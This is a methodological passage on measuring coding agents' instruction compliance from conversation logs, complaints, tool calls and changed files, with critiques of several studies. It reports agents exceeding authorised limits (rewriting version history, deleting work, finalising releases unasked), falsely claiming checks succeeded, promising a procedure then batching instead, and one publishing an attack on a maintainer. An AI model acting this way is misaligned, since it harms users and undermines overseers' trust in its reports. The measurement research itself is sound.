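The 40% deviation rate in *agent compliance analysis* applies to all 6,811 exchanges only if agents deviated about as often in the ambiguous ones as in the 1,816 with a clear signal. Without that assumption, the counts are consistent with a much wider range of rates.

The compliance rate is 16.0% (1,090 of 6,811 exchanges) if the agent followed the instruction in none of the ambiguous exchanges, and 88.7% (6,039 exchanges) if it did so in all of them. Both figures count the 46 clarified exchanges as not followed. By the same reasoning, the deviation rate is between 10.7% (726 exchanges) and 83.3% (5,675 exchanges).

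Economists call these worst-case bounds and associate them with Charles Manski. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, start from a simple identity:

overall rate = (rate among observed cases × share observed) + (rate among missing cases × share missing)

The only unknown is the rate among missing cases, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds on the overall rate, and the distance between them equals the share of missing cases. For the 500 threads, that distance is 72.7 percentage points.

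Horowitz and Manski's own example is almost the same size. An American survey sought employment data for 6,812 people and got it for 5,556, of whom 78.0% had jobs. Since 18.4% of the answers were missing, the employment rate could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error added only about one percentage point at each end.

Sampling error is similarly small for the 500 threads, about one point on either bound, assuming the exchanges are independent. Labelling the project's other 4,156 threads with the same patterns would reduce that error, but the gap between the bounds would barely change if about 73% of the new exchanges were also ambiguous.

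The bounds also depend on the existing labels being correct. If one in five of the "complied" labels were really deviations, the upper bound on deviation would rise from 83.3% to 86.5%.

### What narrows the range

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the ambiguous exchanges. Suppose raters examined 200 of them and found 10 deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the deviation rate among ambiguous exchanges would be about 2.7% to 9.0%, which would put the overall rate between roughly 13% and 17%. These ranges assume that the raters could decide every case. If they could not decide 20 of the 200, those cases alone would leave about 7 percentage points of the overall rate unresolved.

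Assumptions about the ambiguous exchanges can narrow the range without new data. If they contain deviations no more often than exchanges with a clear signal, the overall deviation rate is at most 39.7%. If only 5% of them contain a deviation, the overall rate is about 14%.

If the 5% figure is right, there would be about 973 deviations, of which 726 (75%) left a recognisable sign. The agent would have complied in about 5,792 exchanges, of which only 1,090 (19%) left one. A deviation would therefore be about four times as likely as compliance to leave a sign. Tang and colleagues observe that conversation logs are more likely to show reported failures than confirmed successes, which supports the direction of this difference. But agents often announce success without being asked, which makes compliance more visible, and users can't complain about deviations they haven't noticed. The message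 counts alone can't establish the actual ratio.

A language model's reading of each exchange can also help. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) studied missing customer ratings in partly simulated experiments with real customer-service dialogues. Language-model readings of the dialogues narrowed the range of possible average ratings by about 89%. The readings did not have to predict the ratings accurately, but among customers with the same true rating and recorded characteristics, they had to be unrelated to whether the customer submitted a rating.

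That condition is difficult to meet when the missing information is a comment in the transcript, such as "I told you not to touch migrations." Unlike a customer's star rating, the comment is part of the text that the model would read, so the model's verdict would depend partly on whether somebody had commented. Hiding the user's reply and the agent's closing claim from the model would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because the deviations that users fail to mention may also be the hardest for a model to spot.

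### Silence after a complaint

Even when an exchange begins with an explicit complaint, the transcript often doesn't show how it was resolved. All 16,118 of Tang and colleagues' episodes involve a developer correcting or pushing back against the agent, yet 90.67% of them have an unknown resolution. This shows how seldom developers report that a correction worked. The figure concerns whether the problem was fixed, however, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents' compliance is unknown.

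Careless reading explains few of the episodes labelled as having no visible resolution. Two human annotators agreed on whether the resolution was visible in 92% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the language model that labelled the full set matched the answer they settled on 96% of the time.

Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Developers who repaired the code without saying so are not counted, so Tang and colleagues consider the takeover figure a likely underestimate. When episodes with no visible resolution are included, the share fixed after pushback falls to 8.5%.

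Users also leave some types of failure unmentioned more often than others. Tang and colleagues expect developers to object when an agent breaks a stated constraint or does unrequested work, but to fix a small coding error in the editor without comment. They found violated constraints in 38.3% of episodes and faulty implementation in 17.8%. If, to use invented rates, developers had objected to 80% of the violated constraints and 40% of the faulty implementations, the two problems would actually have been almost equally common. Ranking failures by how often they appear in conversation can therefore reflect which ones people mention.

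### Four ways to handle ambiguous exchanges

Applied to the same 500 threads, the usual treatments give very different answers.

| Treatment | Deviation rate | Assumption about ambiguous exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40.0% | They contain deviations about as often as the rest |
| Count them as compliance | 10.7% | None contains a deviation |
| Keep a third label | 10.7% to 83.3% | None |
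| Seek other evidence | About 14% if it finds deviations in 5% | The new evidence is accurate |

Dropping ambiguous exchanges makes the result depend on how much the agent says. For example, Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its replies short could have made the agent report success less often. If half of the 1,090 "complied" exchanges had lacked confirming words and been dropped, the reported deviation rate would have risen from 40% to 57% with no change in what the agent did.

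Researchers sometimes defend dropping cases, or filling them in with predictions, by showing that the observed and missing cases look alike. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings and corrected its errors using the sessions that users had rated. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. They compared the two groups on 15 features and found only one moderate difference, with users sending more messages in rated sessions. This is useful evidence, but the groups could match on all 15 features and still differ in satisfaction. Horowitz and Manski call that kind of assumption untestable, because checking it would require the missing data. Without the assumption, a mean rating of 4.07 from 5% of sessions would be compatible with a true mean anywhere from 1.15 to 4.95.

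Counting silence as compliance avoids the problem with talkative agents but depends on how closely users check the work. If users stopped reading the changes and half of the 726 deviations went unmentioned, the measured deviation rate would fall from 10.7% to 5.3%, and the agent would appear to have improved because users were paying less attention. This method is safest when users could hardly miss a violation, as with a request to answer in French.

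A third label for ambiguous exchanges avoids both errors, as long as their share is reported alongside the other results. But the resulting range for the deviation rate is often too wide to compare two agents or two releases. If each agent's rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 83%, even a large difference between them could go undetected.

For most practical questions, resolving the ambiguous exchanges therefore requires evidence from outside the conversation. The *open questions* page suggests linking threads to the project's version history and automated test results.

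## The user's next message as evidence

The user's reply is the closest thing in a conversation to an independent check on the agent. Keyword lists miss many complaints, but a language model can recognise them by reading the reply together with what came before. Two large studies of coding agents use this approach, one labelling each user message separately and the other looking for complaints across whole sessions.

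### How SWE-chat labels a message

Baumann and colleagues define pushback as a message that resists or redirects the agent instead of simply carrying the work forward. Their classifier, a language model, puts each message in one of four categories:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes the requirements ("you changed the wrong file").
- **Rejection:** the user refuses or reverts the work without giving a specific correction ("undo that").
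- **Failure report:** the user reports that the result doesn't work ("the tests are failing").
- **Non-pushback:** the user sets a new task, asks a question or builds on the result ("good, also add unit tests").

The classifier receives the whole transcript up to the message it labels, which makes each label expensive. Baumann and colleagues therefore used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, although the larger GPT-5.4 matched human labels somewhat more often in their tests.

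For doubtful cases, the prompt also tells the model to lean toward pushback if the message contains words such as "undo", "wrong", "broken" or "never mind", and away from it if the message reads like a standalone next step with no negative reaction. Vocabulary therefore matters only as a tiebreaker. "Add a test for the wrong password" is unlikely to be misread, because the context shows that the user is asking for something new. The model is more likely to miss a polite correction such as "Restore the old version of the migrations folder", which could easily pass for the next task.

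Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working, are counted separately. In the current data, users pushed back in 45.7% of exchanges and interrupted in another 4.5%, which together add up to about the 50% in the paper's abstract. Both figures cover only Claude Code, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions in the collection.

Other papers cite lower numbers. Tang and colleagues, for example, give 41% for pushback and 5% for interruptions, from the first release of the data in April 2026. The September release has more than three times as many sessions and covers 707 repositories (the projects the sessions belong to), up from 205. The difference between the releases is weak evidence that agents got worse over the summer, because the releases cover different sets of developers and projects, and the rates within the newer data stayed fairly stable from January to September.

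### Why pushback is not deviation

The examples that Baumann and colleagues give their classifier show how little a pushback label may reveal about compliance.

| Message | Label | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I said X not Y" | Correction | The agent probably deviated |
| "actually the API uses POST not GET" | Correction | The agent got a fact wrong, which the user may never have mentioned |
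| "on second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | The user withdrew an instruction |
| "undo that" | Rejection | The user doesn't want the result, whether or not they asked for it |
| "it's still crashing" | Failure report | The task isn't finished, but the agent may have kept to every constraint |

An agent that had written the tests as instructed would still receive the third message, and the exchange would count toward the 45.7%. Reporting the three kinds of pushback separately would not fix this, because the correction category includes both instructions the agent broke and instructions the user changed.

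The study also gives a rough idea of how often users change direction. A language model classified each session by the user's dominant behaviour, and one type was the "mind changer", who revises the overall goal partway through. This type made up 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. Complete changes of goal therefore seem uncommon, but a single message telling the agent to drop the tests would rarely have counted, because the model labelled only the dominant pattern.

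The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but sends precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Some of those corrections repeat an instruction the agent ignored. Others settle details that the original request left open, so the agent hadn't broken any instruction about them.

Interruptions are equally mixed evidence. In one published example, a user asked for a change to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which is good evidence of a deviation. But users also interrupt when Claude Code finishes planning and is about to start work. The tool call that ends its planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, yet it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted exchanges. Planning mode is meant to give users the choice to turn down a plan, so a rejected plan doesn't by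 itself show that the agent deviated.

How often users push back also depends on the kind of work. The rate reached 74% for work on user interfaces and for debugging version-control metadata. The metadata sessions come mostly from the repository of Entire.io, whose tool collects the sessions, so their rate may partly reflect one team's habits. Users can easily see a misplaced button on a web page, but they may not notice an unwanted change to a database script for weeks. Comparing pushback rates between agents is therefore risky unless the agents do similar work.

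The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret. A Stanford page presents the data of Baumann and colleagues as a benchmark in which the agent scores 1 for "accepted" if the user's next message contains no pushback, and 0 otherwise. The agent in the invented session broke two of its three instructions, but it would score 1 because the user's next message asks for a change to the README.

### Linking a complaint to an instruction

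Labelling one message at a time doesn't record which instruction the user thinks the agent broke. Tang and colleagues looked for the complaint and the instruction together. They combined 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that exports coding chats as text files, with 5,785 from SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. Some took place in code editors with agents such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and others on the command line with agents such as Claude Code. SWE-chat supplied more than two-thirds of the command-line sessions, so this study and the SWE-chat study are not independent.

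GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole because, as Tang and colleagues explain, a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. To fit long sessions into the model's input, they kept every user message in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns. When they repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without these cuts, 81.8% of the episodes found by either run appeared in both. The cuts therefore changed some results, although two identical runs might also have disagreed slightly.

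For each breakdown it found, the model wrote a short record of what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer responded and what consequences the problem had. Each record had to include at least one quotation tied to a numbered turn. The model also rated its confidence, and the researchers dropped records with low ratings.

Annotators checked 200 of the final records and found that every quotation appeared in the original session. But a record can quote the session accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the first pass produced many false claims. Tang and colleagues read 100 first-pass records and found two recurring errors.

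First, the model applied its own norms. It was instructed to record a problem only if the developer had objected, but it also faulted agents for things that had bothered nobody. For example, if an agent adds a log message while fixing a bug and the developer replies "great, now deploy it", the model might record that the agent exceeded its task or should have asked first. Errors of this general kind account for 42% of the records that Tang and colleagues rejected.

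Second, it wrongly marked agents as at fault when the log lacked relevant information, such as edits made outside the exported chat or a file of project rules that the agent was following. These errors account for the other 58%.

A second pass by GPT-5.4 dealt with both errors. The model was given only the record and its quotations, and judged whether a neutral reader would accept the claim on that evidence. If not, it chose a reason, usually from a list of eight, such as an unrequested action that nobody objected to. It kept 53.9% of the 29,896 records, leaving 16,118 episodes.

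Much of the improvement came from the list of reasons. In a test without it, the model kept 74% of the records instead of 56%, and when the researchers read 30 newly accepted records, they found that 27 were false. The first prompt had already asked for direct evidence and for precision over completeness, but those general instructions were evidently not enough. The model did better when the prompt described the specific mistakes to avoid.

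The total does not seem to depend heavily on which model is used. On a separate set of 500 sessions, the full procedure yielded 362 valid episodes with Claude Opus 4.8 and 340 with GPT-5.4. But both models followed the same prompts, so their agreement cannot rule out a flaw in the prompts.

### Far fewer episodes than complaints

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. The first release of SWE-chat, which covers much of the same material, had pushback in 41% of exchanges. Most messages that count as pushback in SWE-chat therefore led to no separate episode in Tang and colleagues' study.

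Several differences in method contribute to the gap between the numbers. Tang and colleagues asked for episodes that materially impeded the developer's progress, which excludes small adjustments. Five complaints about one bug can count as a single episode. A message in which the user changes their mind should not produce an episode, because it doesn't show that the agent misunderstood or disobeyed them. The procedure also favors precision, which probably lowers the count further. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes, but the gap is too large to treat the pushback rate as a deviation rate.

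Some of the 16,118 episodes are not deviations. Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven main forms, and an episode can take more than one form.

| Form | Share of episodes | Relation to deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | A deviation by definition |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | Often unclear, since 44% of these followed an underspecified request |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | A false claim about the work, which may accompany a deviation |
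| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | A failed task, not necessarily a broken constraint |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | A technical mistake |
| Unrequested work | 10.20% | A deviation if the user had limited the scope |
| Malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | A technical mistake |

Constraint violations are the closest match to deviations. The category covers breaches of instructions the developer stated literally, including prohibitions and required steps. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, while others marked tasks as done without the approval they had been told to wait for. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

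The boundary is less clear in practice. In the episode that Tang and colleagues chose to represent this category, a developer wanted to add passwordless login. The agent reconfigured the service that held the user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing user data. According to the record, the agent violated a constraint that it should have inferred once the loss became visible. That is a serious failure, but the record includes no quote of an earlier instruction to preserve the data. The developer's first complaint arguably served as one for the agent's later changes, which threatened to delete the accounts again.

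The study also assigned causes to constraint violations. It attributed 73.68% of them to "instruction-following failure", a label reserved for cases where nothing more specific, such as an ambiguous request or lost context, accounts for the behaviour. For most violations, then, the stated cause adds little to the description of what happened. It attributed another 4.91% to an agent's default habits overriding a stated preference, as when an agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer had asked it to keep minimal.

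A count of violations also doesn't distinguish trivial violations from serious ones. Across all forms, 90.50% of episodes led only to extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

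### The command line and the editor

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of recorded problems in command-line sessions and 32.26% in editor sessions, while faulty implementations made up 8.49% and 22.89%. Because these are shares of recorded problems, and editor sessions had more problems per message, they don't show that command-line agents disobey more often.

Combining the shares with the overall rates gives a different ranking.

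| | Command line | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 100 user messages | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| Constraint violations as a share of episodes | 49.49% | 32.26% |
| Constraint violations per 100 user messages | about 2.5 | about 4.3 |
| Constraint violations per 100 sessions | about 34 | about 28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Command-line agents had fewer violations per message but more per session, because their sessions contained more messages. None of these rates uses the number of instructions that applied, which a compliance rate would need. A command-line user may well put ten constraints into one long message, while an editor user might spread them over several short ones.

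Tang and colleagues suggest that developers work more closely with editor agents and hand broader tasks to command-line agents. They don't claim that the setting causes the difference, since the agents and tasks also differ. The pattern also held among SpecStory sessions alone, where constraint violations made up 44.75% of episodes on the command line and 32.26% in editors.

### A falling rate and a rising share

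Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month, based on the slope that Tang and colleagues report. Constraint violations grew as a share of episodes in both command-line and editor sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share overall, but the rise was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

Violations of instructions can make up a growing share of users' complaints even as they become less frequent. As an invented example, suppose agents drew 20 complaints per 100 messages at the start, 30% of them about violations, and 8 per 100 at the end, 45% of them about violations. Violations would have dropped from 6 per 100 messages to 3.6, even though their share rose by half.

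The overall rate would have fallen even if neither kind of agent had improved, because command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message and make up more of the data in the later months. The separate regressions for the two settings cover the shares of each form, so they do not show how much of the overall decline remains after accounting for this shift.

Tang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the changing mix of complaints. Developers of AI models can easily reward an agent in training for code that runs and passes tests, but it is harder to measure whether the agent obeyed the user's constraints and reported its work honestly. Coding mistakes would then decline faster than broken instructions. Users may also have started giving agents more constraints, giving them more to break. Complaints alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not show how many instructions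 the agents followed.

Developers' habits can also be mistaken for a property of the agents. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had an episode 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Tang and colleagues interpret this as problems persisting from session to session, and some probably do, such as a recurring mismatch between the agent's commands and the developer's operating system. But some developers complain more readily than others, and their repositories would show the same pattern even if every agent made the same number of mistakes.

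### Deviations without a complaint

The study counts a problem only if the developer objected to it. The first prompt instructed GPT-5.4 not to infer problems that the developer might have noticed privately or fixed outside the chat. This helps keep the model from judging the agent by its own norms, but it also excludes cases where it is clear from the log that the agent broke an instruction and the developer didn't object.

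In the invented session, the log contains an instruction not to touch the migrations folder, followed by a tool call that edits a file there, so a reader can identify the deviation without an opinion about good behaviour. The user's next message is about the README and doesn't show whether they missed the edit, accepted it or quietly undid it. Because the user didn't complain, the procedure records neither the edit nor the skipped test suite.

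The model reads each session as a whole, so it can connect a later complaint to the original prohibition only if both are in the same session. If the user discovered the edit the next morning and complained in a new session, the text the model read would not include the original instruction.

Users leave a lot of agent-written code out of their commits, so silent repair may be common. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 such deletions by hand, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Many of those lines may have been experiments or temporary code, and some users will have objected before deleting them, so the deletions do not measure how often agents deviated from instructions.

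Tang and colleagues' completeness rating does not cover this gap either, because their annotators looked only for episodes with evidence in the conversation. The 16,118 episodes are therefore best understood as a collection of mostly valid complaints, many of which involve broken instructions.

### Complaints posted on X

Some users publish their complaints, which lets researchers find incidents without access to private logs. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be a single unconcealed action against the user's intentions.

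The search covered posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word associated with scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, reduced them to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the posts with their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 or more required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one. That left 895 reports, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

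Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, which was for cases with partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to penalise jokes, promotions and probable user errors, but they acknowledge that some reports may still be inauthentic. People can doctor screenshots, and a genuine screenshot may leave out the instruction that explains the agent's behaviour.

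These counts relate only loosely to compliance, as the highest-scoring incident shows. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not call for any such attack. The behaviour was harmful and apparently unwanted, but the account does not identify an instruction that the agent broke.

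Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise that attracted attention. To check whether people were just talking more about the subject, they compared this rise with two other counts. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

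Neither comparison accounts for how much people used AI agents. If the number of sessions also grew 4.9-fold, the rate of incidents per session would not have changed. A shift in the kind of use could also raise the number of reported incidents. A chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to ignore an instruction and produce a striking screenshot, whereas an agent with access to someone's files can delete them. One widely shared incident may also encourage other users to look for similar behaviour and post it. Users rarely post screenshots of agents that followed instructions.

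People dropped this distinction as they repeated the number. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, describes nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deceiving people. Its title presents a rise in reported incidents as a rise in disobedience. The count cannot support that claim because it includes behaviour that broke no stated instruction and has no denominator.

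Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a reaction nobody thought to look for, but working out how common it is also requires knowing how many people took the medicine. For agents, the equivalent would be the number of sessions each month or, better, the number of instructions users gave.

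## Tool actions and changed files as indirect evidence

Searching for complaints misses the migration edit in the invented session, but a program can find it by comparing the file path in the tool call with the instruction. Someone first has to decide which actions count as following the instruction, and for many instructions this is harder than searching the log.

### Turning an instruction into a test

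Four tests cover most instructions about what an agent should do. Each one searches the session's tool calls in order.

```
appears(log, A)      true if some call matches A
absent(log, A)       true if no call matches A
before(log, A, B)    true if every call matching B has an earlier call matching A
inside(log, P)       true if every edited file is under the path P
```

`appears` suits a required action, `absent` a prohibition, `before` a required order, and `inside` a limit on where the agent may work.

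Suppose the invented session took place in a Python project that uses a program called pytest for its tests. Given a file name, pytest runs the tests in that file. Without one, it runs the full suite. The agent made four calls that matter here:

```
1  edit  src/dates.py
2  run   pytest tests/test_dates.py         passed
3  edit  migrations/0007_dates.py
4  run   git commit -am "Fix date test"     succeeded
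```

The scorer describes what each relevant action looks like in the log and then applies the tests:

```
date_test_passes = a run of pytest on tests/test_dates.py that passed
migration_edit   = an edit to a file under migrations/
full_suite       = a run of pytest with no file named
commit           = a run of git commit

appears(log, date_test_passes)       true
absent(log, migration_edit)          false (call 3)
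before(log, full_suite, commit)      false (call 4 has no full run before it)
```

The tests attribute the fix to the agent and detect both violations. If the user had written "change only files in src", `inside(log, "src/")` would also fail at call 3. It would also flag an edit to the README, which the instruction about migrations allows.

Even these short definitions involve choices. `before` returns true if the agent never commits, so the scorer has to mark that case "not applicable" separately. The user asked the agent to run the test suite but didn't say it had to pass, so a scorer who accepts only a passing run adds a condition, though probably one the user had in mind.

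If the agent had run the full suite between calls 2 and 3, `before` would return true even though the agent changed the project after testing it. A stricter test would look for a full run between the last edit and the commit.

*VISTA* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build web apps from visual designs. Its prompt requires agents to read a screenshot, a file describing the page's structure and a written description before writing each page, and to check the page against all three. The logs show no agent viewing a screenshot in 44.5% of sessions and no page-by-page check in 73.0%. Codex can read images, but it never opened a screenshot in 71.1% of its sessions, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor.

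The screenshot figure is probably the more reliable of the two. An agent has to make a tool call to see a screenshot, so a complete log without that call is strong evidence that it skipped the step. But once the design is in its context, the agent could compare a page with the design and leave little evidence of this in the log.

### What the log leaves out

A tool call records an attempt. If the migration edit had returned a "permission denied" error, the scorer would have to decide whether a failed attempt to break the instruction counts as a violation. For a required action, a failed attempt usually shouldn't count as compliance, but the scorer may need to read more than the last line of output to recognise the failure. In one *VISTA* session, an agent ran a block of checks that was set to stop at the first error, and it stopped because wget, a program for downloading web pages, was missing.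 The agent's closing message still said that the login and page checks had succeeded. A test that only checked whether the command had been run would also count them as successful.

Agents can also change files without using their editing tool. The shell command `sed -i` rewrites a file in place, and a scorer who looks only at edit calls will miss the change. Searching the commands for "migrations/" would catch some of these changes, but not those made by `python manage.py makemigrations`, which creates migration files in projects that use the Django web framework, because that command doesn't contain the folder's path.

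Comparing the project's files before and after the session finds such changes whatever command produced them. But it misses changes the agent later undid, and it may attribute to the agent an edit the user made during the session. The log helps determine who made a change, so it is better to use both.

The same command can also do different things in different projects. `make check` might run the full test suite in one and a spelling check in another. The same action can take several forms, too. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from records of real agent sessions, describes a failed installation that returned an error message. A text-matching rule took the setting `user = true` from that message and checked whether the agent's next call contained it. The agent had written the setting as `-user`, so the rule wrongly reported it missing. A language model that reviewed the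 case found a different problem, which was that the error message listed three possible fixes and the agent had tried none of them.

Gaps in the log affect the four tests differently. If some calls are missing, a recorded migration edit is still a violation, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the agent left the folder alone. Similarly, a recorded call can show that the agent took a required action, but if no such call was recorded, the agent may still have taken it. A careful scorer that finds no matching call in an incomplete log would therefore return "unknown" for both `absent` and `appears`. Such gaps can arise when an agent hands part of its work to other agents and the software stores their calls separately.

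Running a test also doesn't mean that the agent used the result. An agent could run the full suite, get three failures and commit anyway, and it would still pass `before`. The log may include the failures, but it doesn't directly show whether the agent considered them. A later edit to the failing code suggests that it did, while an immediate commit suggests that it ignored the failures or thought them irrelevant.

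For some instructions, no single action shows whether the agent followed them. A user who writes "keep it simple" might object to a new software library, an extra layer of abstraction, or 300 lines of code where 30 would do. A scorer could count the added lines, but a short change can still be convoluted. A language model that reads the tool calls could judge simplicity more directly, though it would also make errors. Conversely, the reads-per-edit figure in the Laurenzo audit measures an action without showing that any instruction required it.

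### Promises compared with actions

A log also lets readers compare what an agent promised with what it did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) opens with an example of a process instruction, which is an instruction about how to do a task. An auditor tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts or other agents. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files with a single batch call.

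To study this, Shin ran 2,031 sessions and defined seven measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Verbal compliance rate | Share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the procedure |
| Actual compliance rate | Share of sessions in which the tool calls show that it did |
| Compliance gap | Verbal compliance rate minus actual compliance rate |
| Instruction compliance rate | Files read individually, divided by all files |
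| Delegation frequency | Batch calls, divided by all tool calls |
| False completion rate | False claims to have finished, divided by all such claims |
| Task accuracy | Planted errors that the agent found, divided by all planted errors |

An agent that read 45 of 50 files individually and the last five in one batch would have an instruction compliance rate of 90% and a delegation frequency of about 2% (one call in 46). In one experiment, Shin counted sessions with a compliance rate of at least 90% as compliant. This session would meet that threshold, though an auditor who had asked the agent to read every file individually might not consider it compliant.

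The planted errors partly address the problem of unread results, since an agent that opened a file without examining it would probably miss the error inside. But a good batch tool might find the same errors, so we cannot tell from task accuracy which method the agent used.

The main result comes from the first experiment, which ran ten sessions for each of six models. No model read any of the 50 files individually, and Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten of its sessions. These sessions used the plainest of four prompt wordings, which Shin gives as "check these files". If the user asked for nothing more, a batch call did not violate any instruction. Claude's promises suggest that the prompt also asked for individual reading, but Shin's description of the wordings doesn't make this clear.

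Results changed with the other wordings. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, Llama 3.3 70B read 10% of them that way, and GPT-4o read none. The average across the six models was 65.5%. The average was higher, 74.7%, when the prompt mentioned a deadline the next day, even though a deadline is, if anything, a reason to batch read, which is faster. The measure therefore seems to reflect more than whether an agent follows a stated procedure.

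Compliance also depended on the task. One task required agents to scan files for personal data, mask it and only then analyse the files. Agents complied in 4% of sessions, even though they had no batch tool that might have encouraged them to break the instruction. Another task required agents to record a reason for each decision, and they complied in 97% of sessions. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful-looking text, such as explanations, without checking the order of the agent's actions. Models often explain their decisions without being told to, so in some of the compliant sessions the agents may not have been following the instruction.

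Two further experiments tried to change the agents' behaviour. In the first, removing the batch tool raised the average share of files that three models read individually from 0% to 74.7%. This is weak evidence of greater obedience, because the agents had lost their main alternative to reading files individually. The second was more informative. After a single corrective message during the session, agents followed the procedure in all 30 sessions that used the plain wording, so the shortcut was evidently a default they could abandon when a user objected.

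All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The distinction between promises and actions doesn't depend on those rates.

### Whether readers can tell from the text

Shin also asked ten volunteers without relevant expertise to distinguish genuine compliance from false and partial compliance in 29 matched pairs of sessions, using the text alone. One volunteer knew about the tool calls, so Shin left that person out of the main analysis. Agreement among the other nine was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.130, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With all ten, kappa was 0.074.

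By majority vote, the nine raters identified none of the 15 compliant responses. Guessing could produce this result. If a majority means at least five of the nine, raters who guessed evenly among three labels would agree on "compliant" for about two of the 15 responses on average, and they would do so for none of the 15 about one time in ten. The raters may also have been reluctant to choose "compliant" in a study about false promises.

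Six language models classified the same 29 responses based on their text and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. Shin calls these results preliminary and compares them with a chance level of about 33%. But 15 of the 29 responses were compliant, so a program that always answered "compliant" would be right 52% of the time, near the top of the models' range. A program that scored the tool calls matched human reference labels at least 95% of the time when it only had to decide yes or no.

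Shin goes further and claims to prove that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The proof separates the agent's behaviour *B* into the part that its text *Y* predicts, E[*B* | *Y*], and a remainder:

D = B − E[B | Y]

It then assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*, which implies that a rater who sees only the text can learn nothing about *D*.

The problem is the assumption that *D* is independent of *Y*. Suppose *B* is 1 when the agent complied and 0 when it did not. If some texts made compliance more likely than others but still left it uncertain, the possible values of *D* would change with the text, so *D* would depend on *Y*. Apart from the trivial case in which the text always settles whether the agent complied, the assumption holds only if compliance is equally likely whatever the agent writes. The proof is therefore circular. In practice, some agents reveal a shortcut,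 for instance by mentioning that they processed the files together.

The experiment gives a more modest reason to prefer tool calls. Nine people working from text alone rarely agreed on what had happened, although the logs showed it clearly. The paper has a single author and few volunteers, and raters experienced with coding agents might do better.

### Turning context files into scripts

Changed files can provide evidence even without a transcript. Voria and colleagues tested the standing instructions in projects' context files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories, then matched each commit to the version in force when the agent made it.

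A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, first extracted candidate instructions and judged whether each was explicit, actionable and observable in the project's files. For each instruction that met all three criteria, it described what compliance would look like. For example, if the instruction was to write method names in camelCase, every method name that a commit added or changed should use camelCase.

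A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, then wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction. Separately, it wrote ten test cases, each with one invented commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues ran every script on every test case. They accepted a script if it passed at least two cases and its results overlapped by at least 60% with those of another script.

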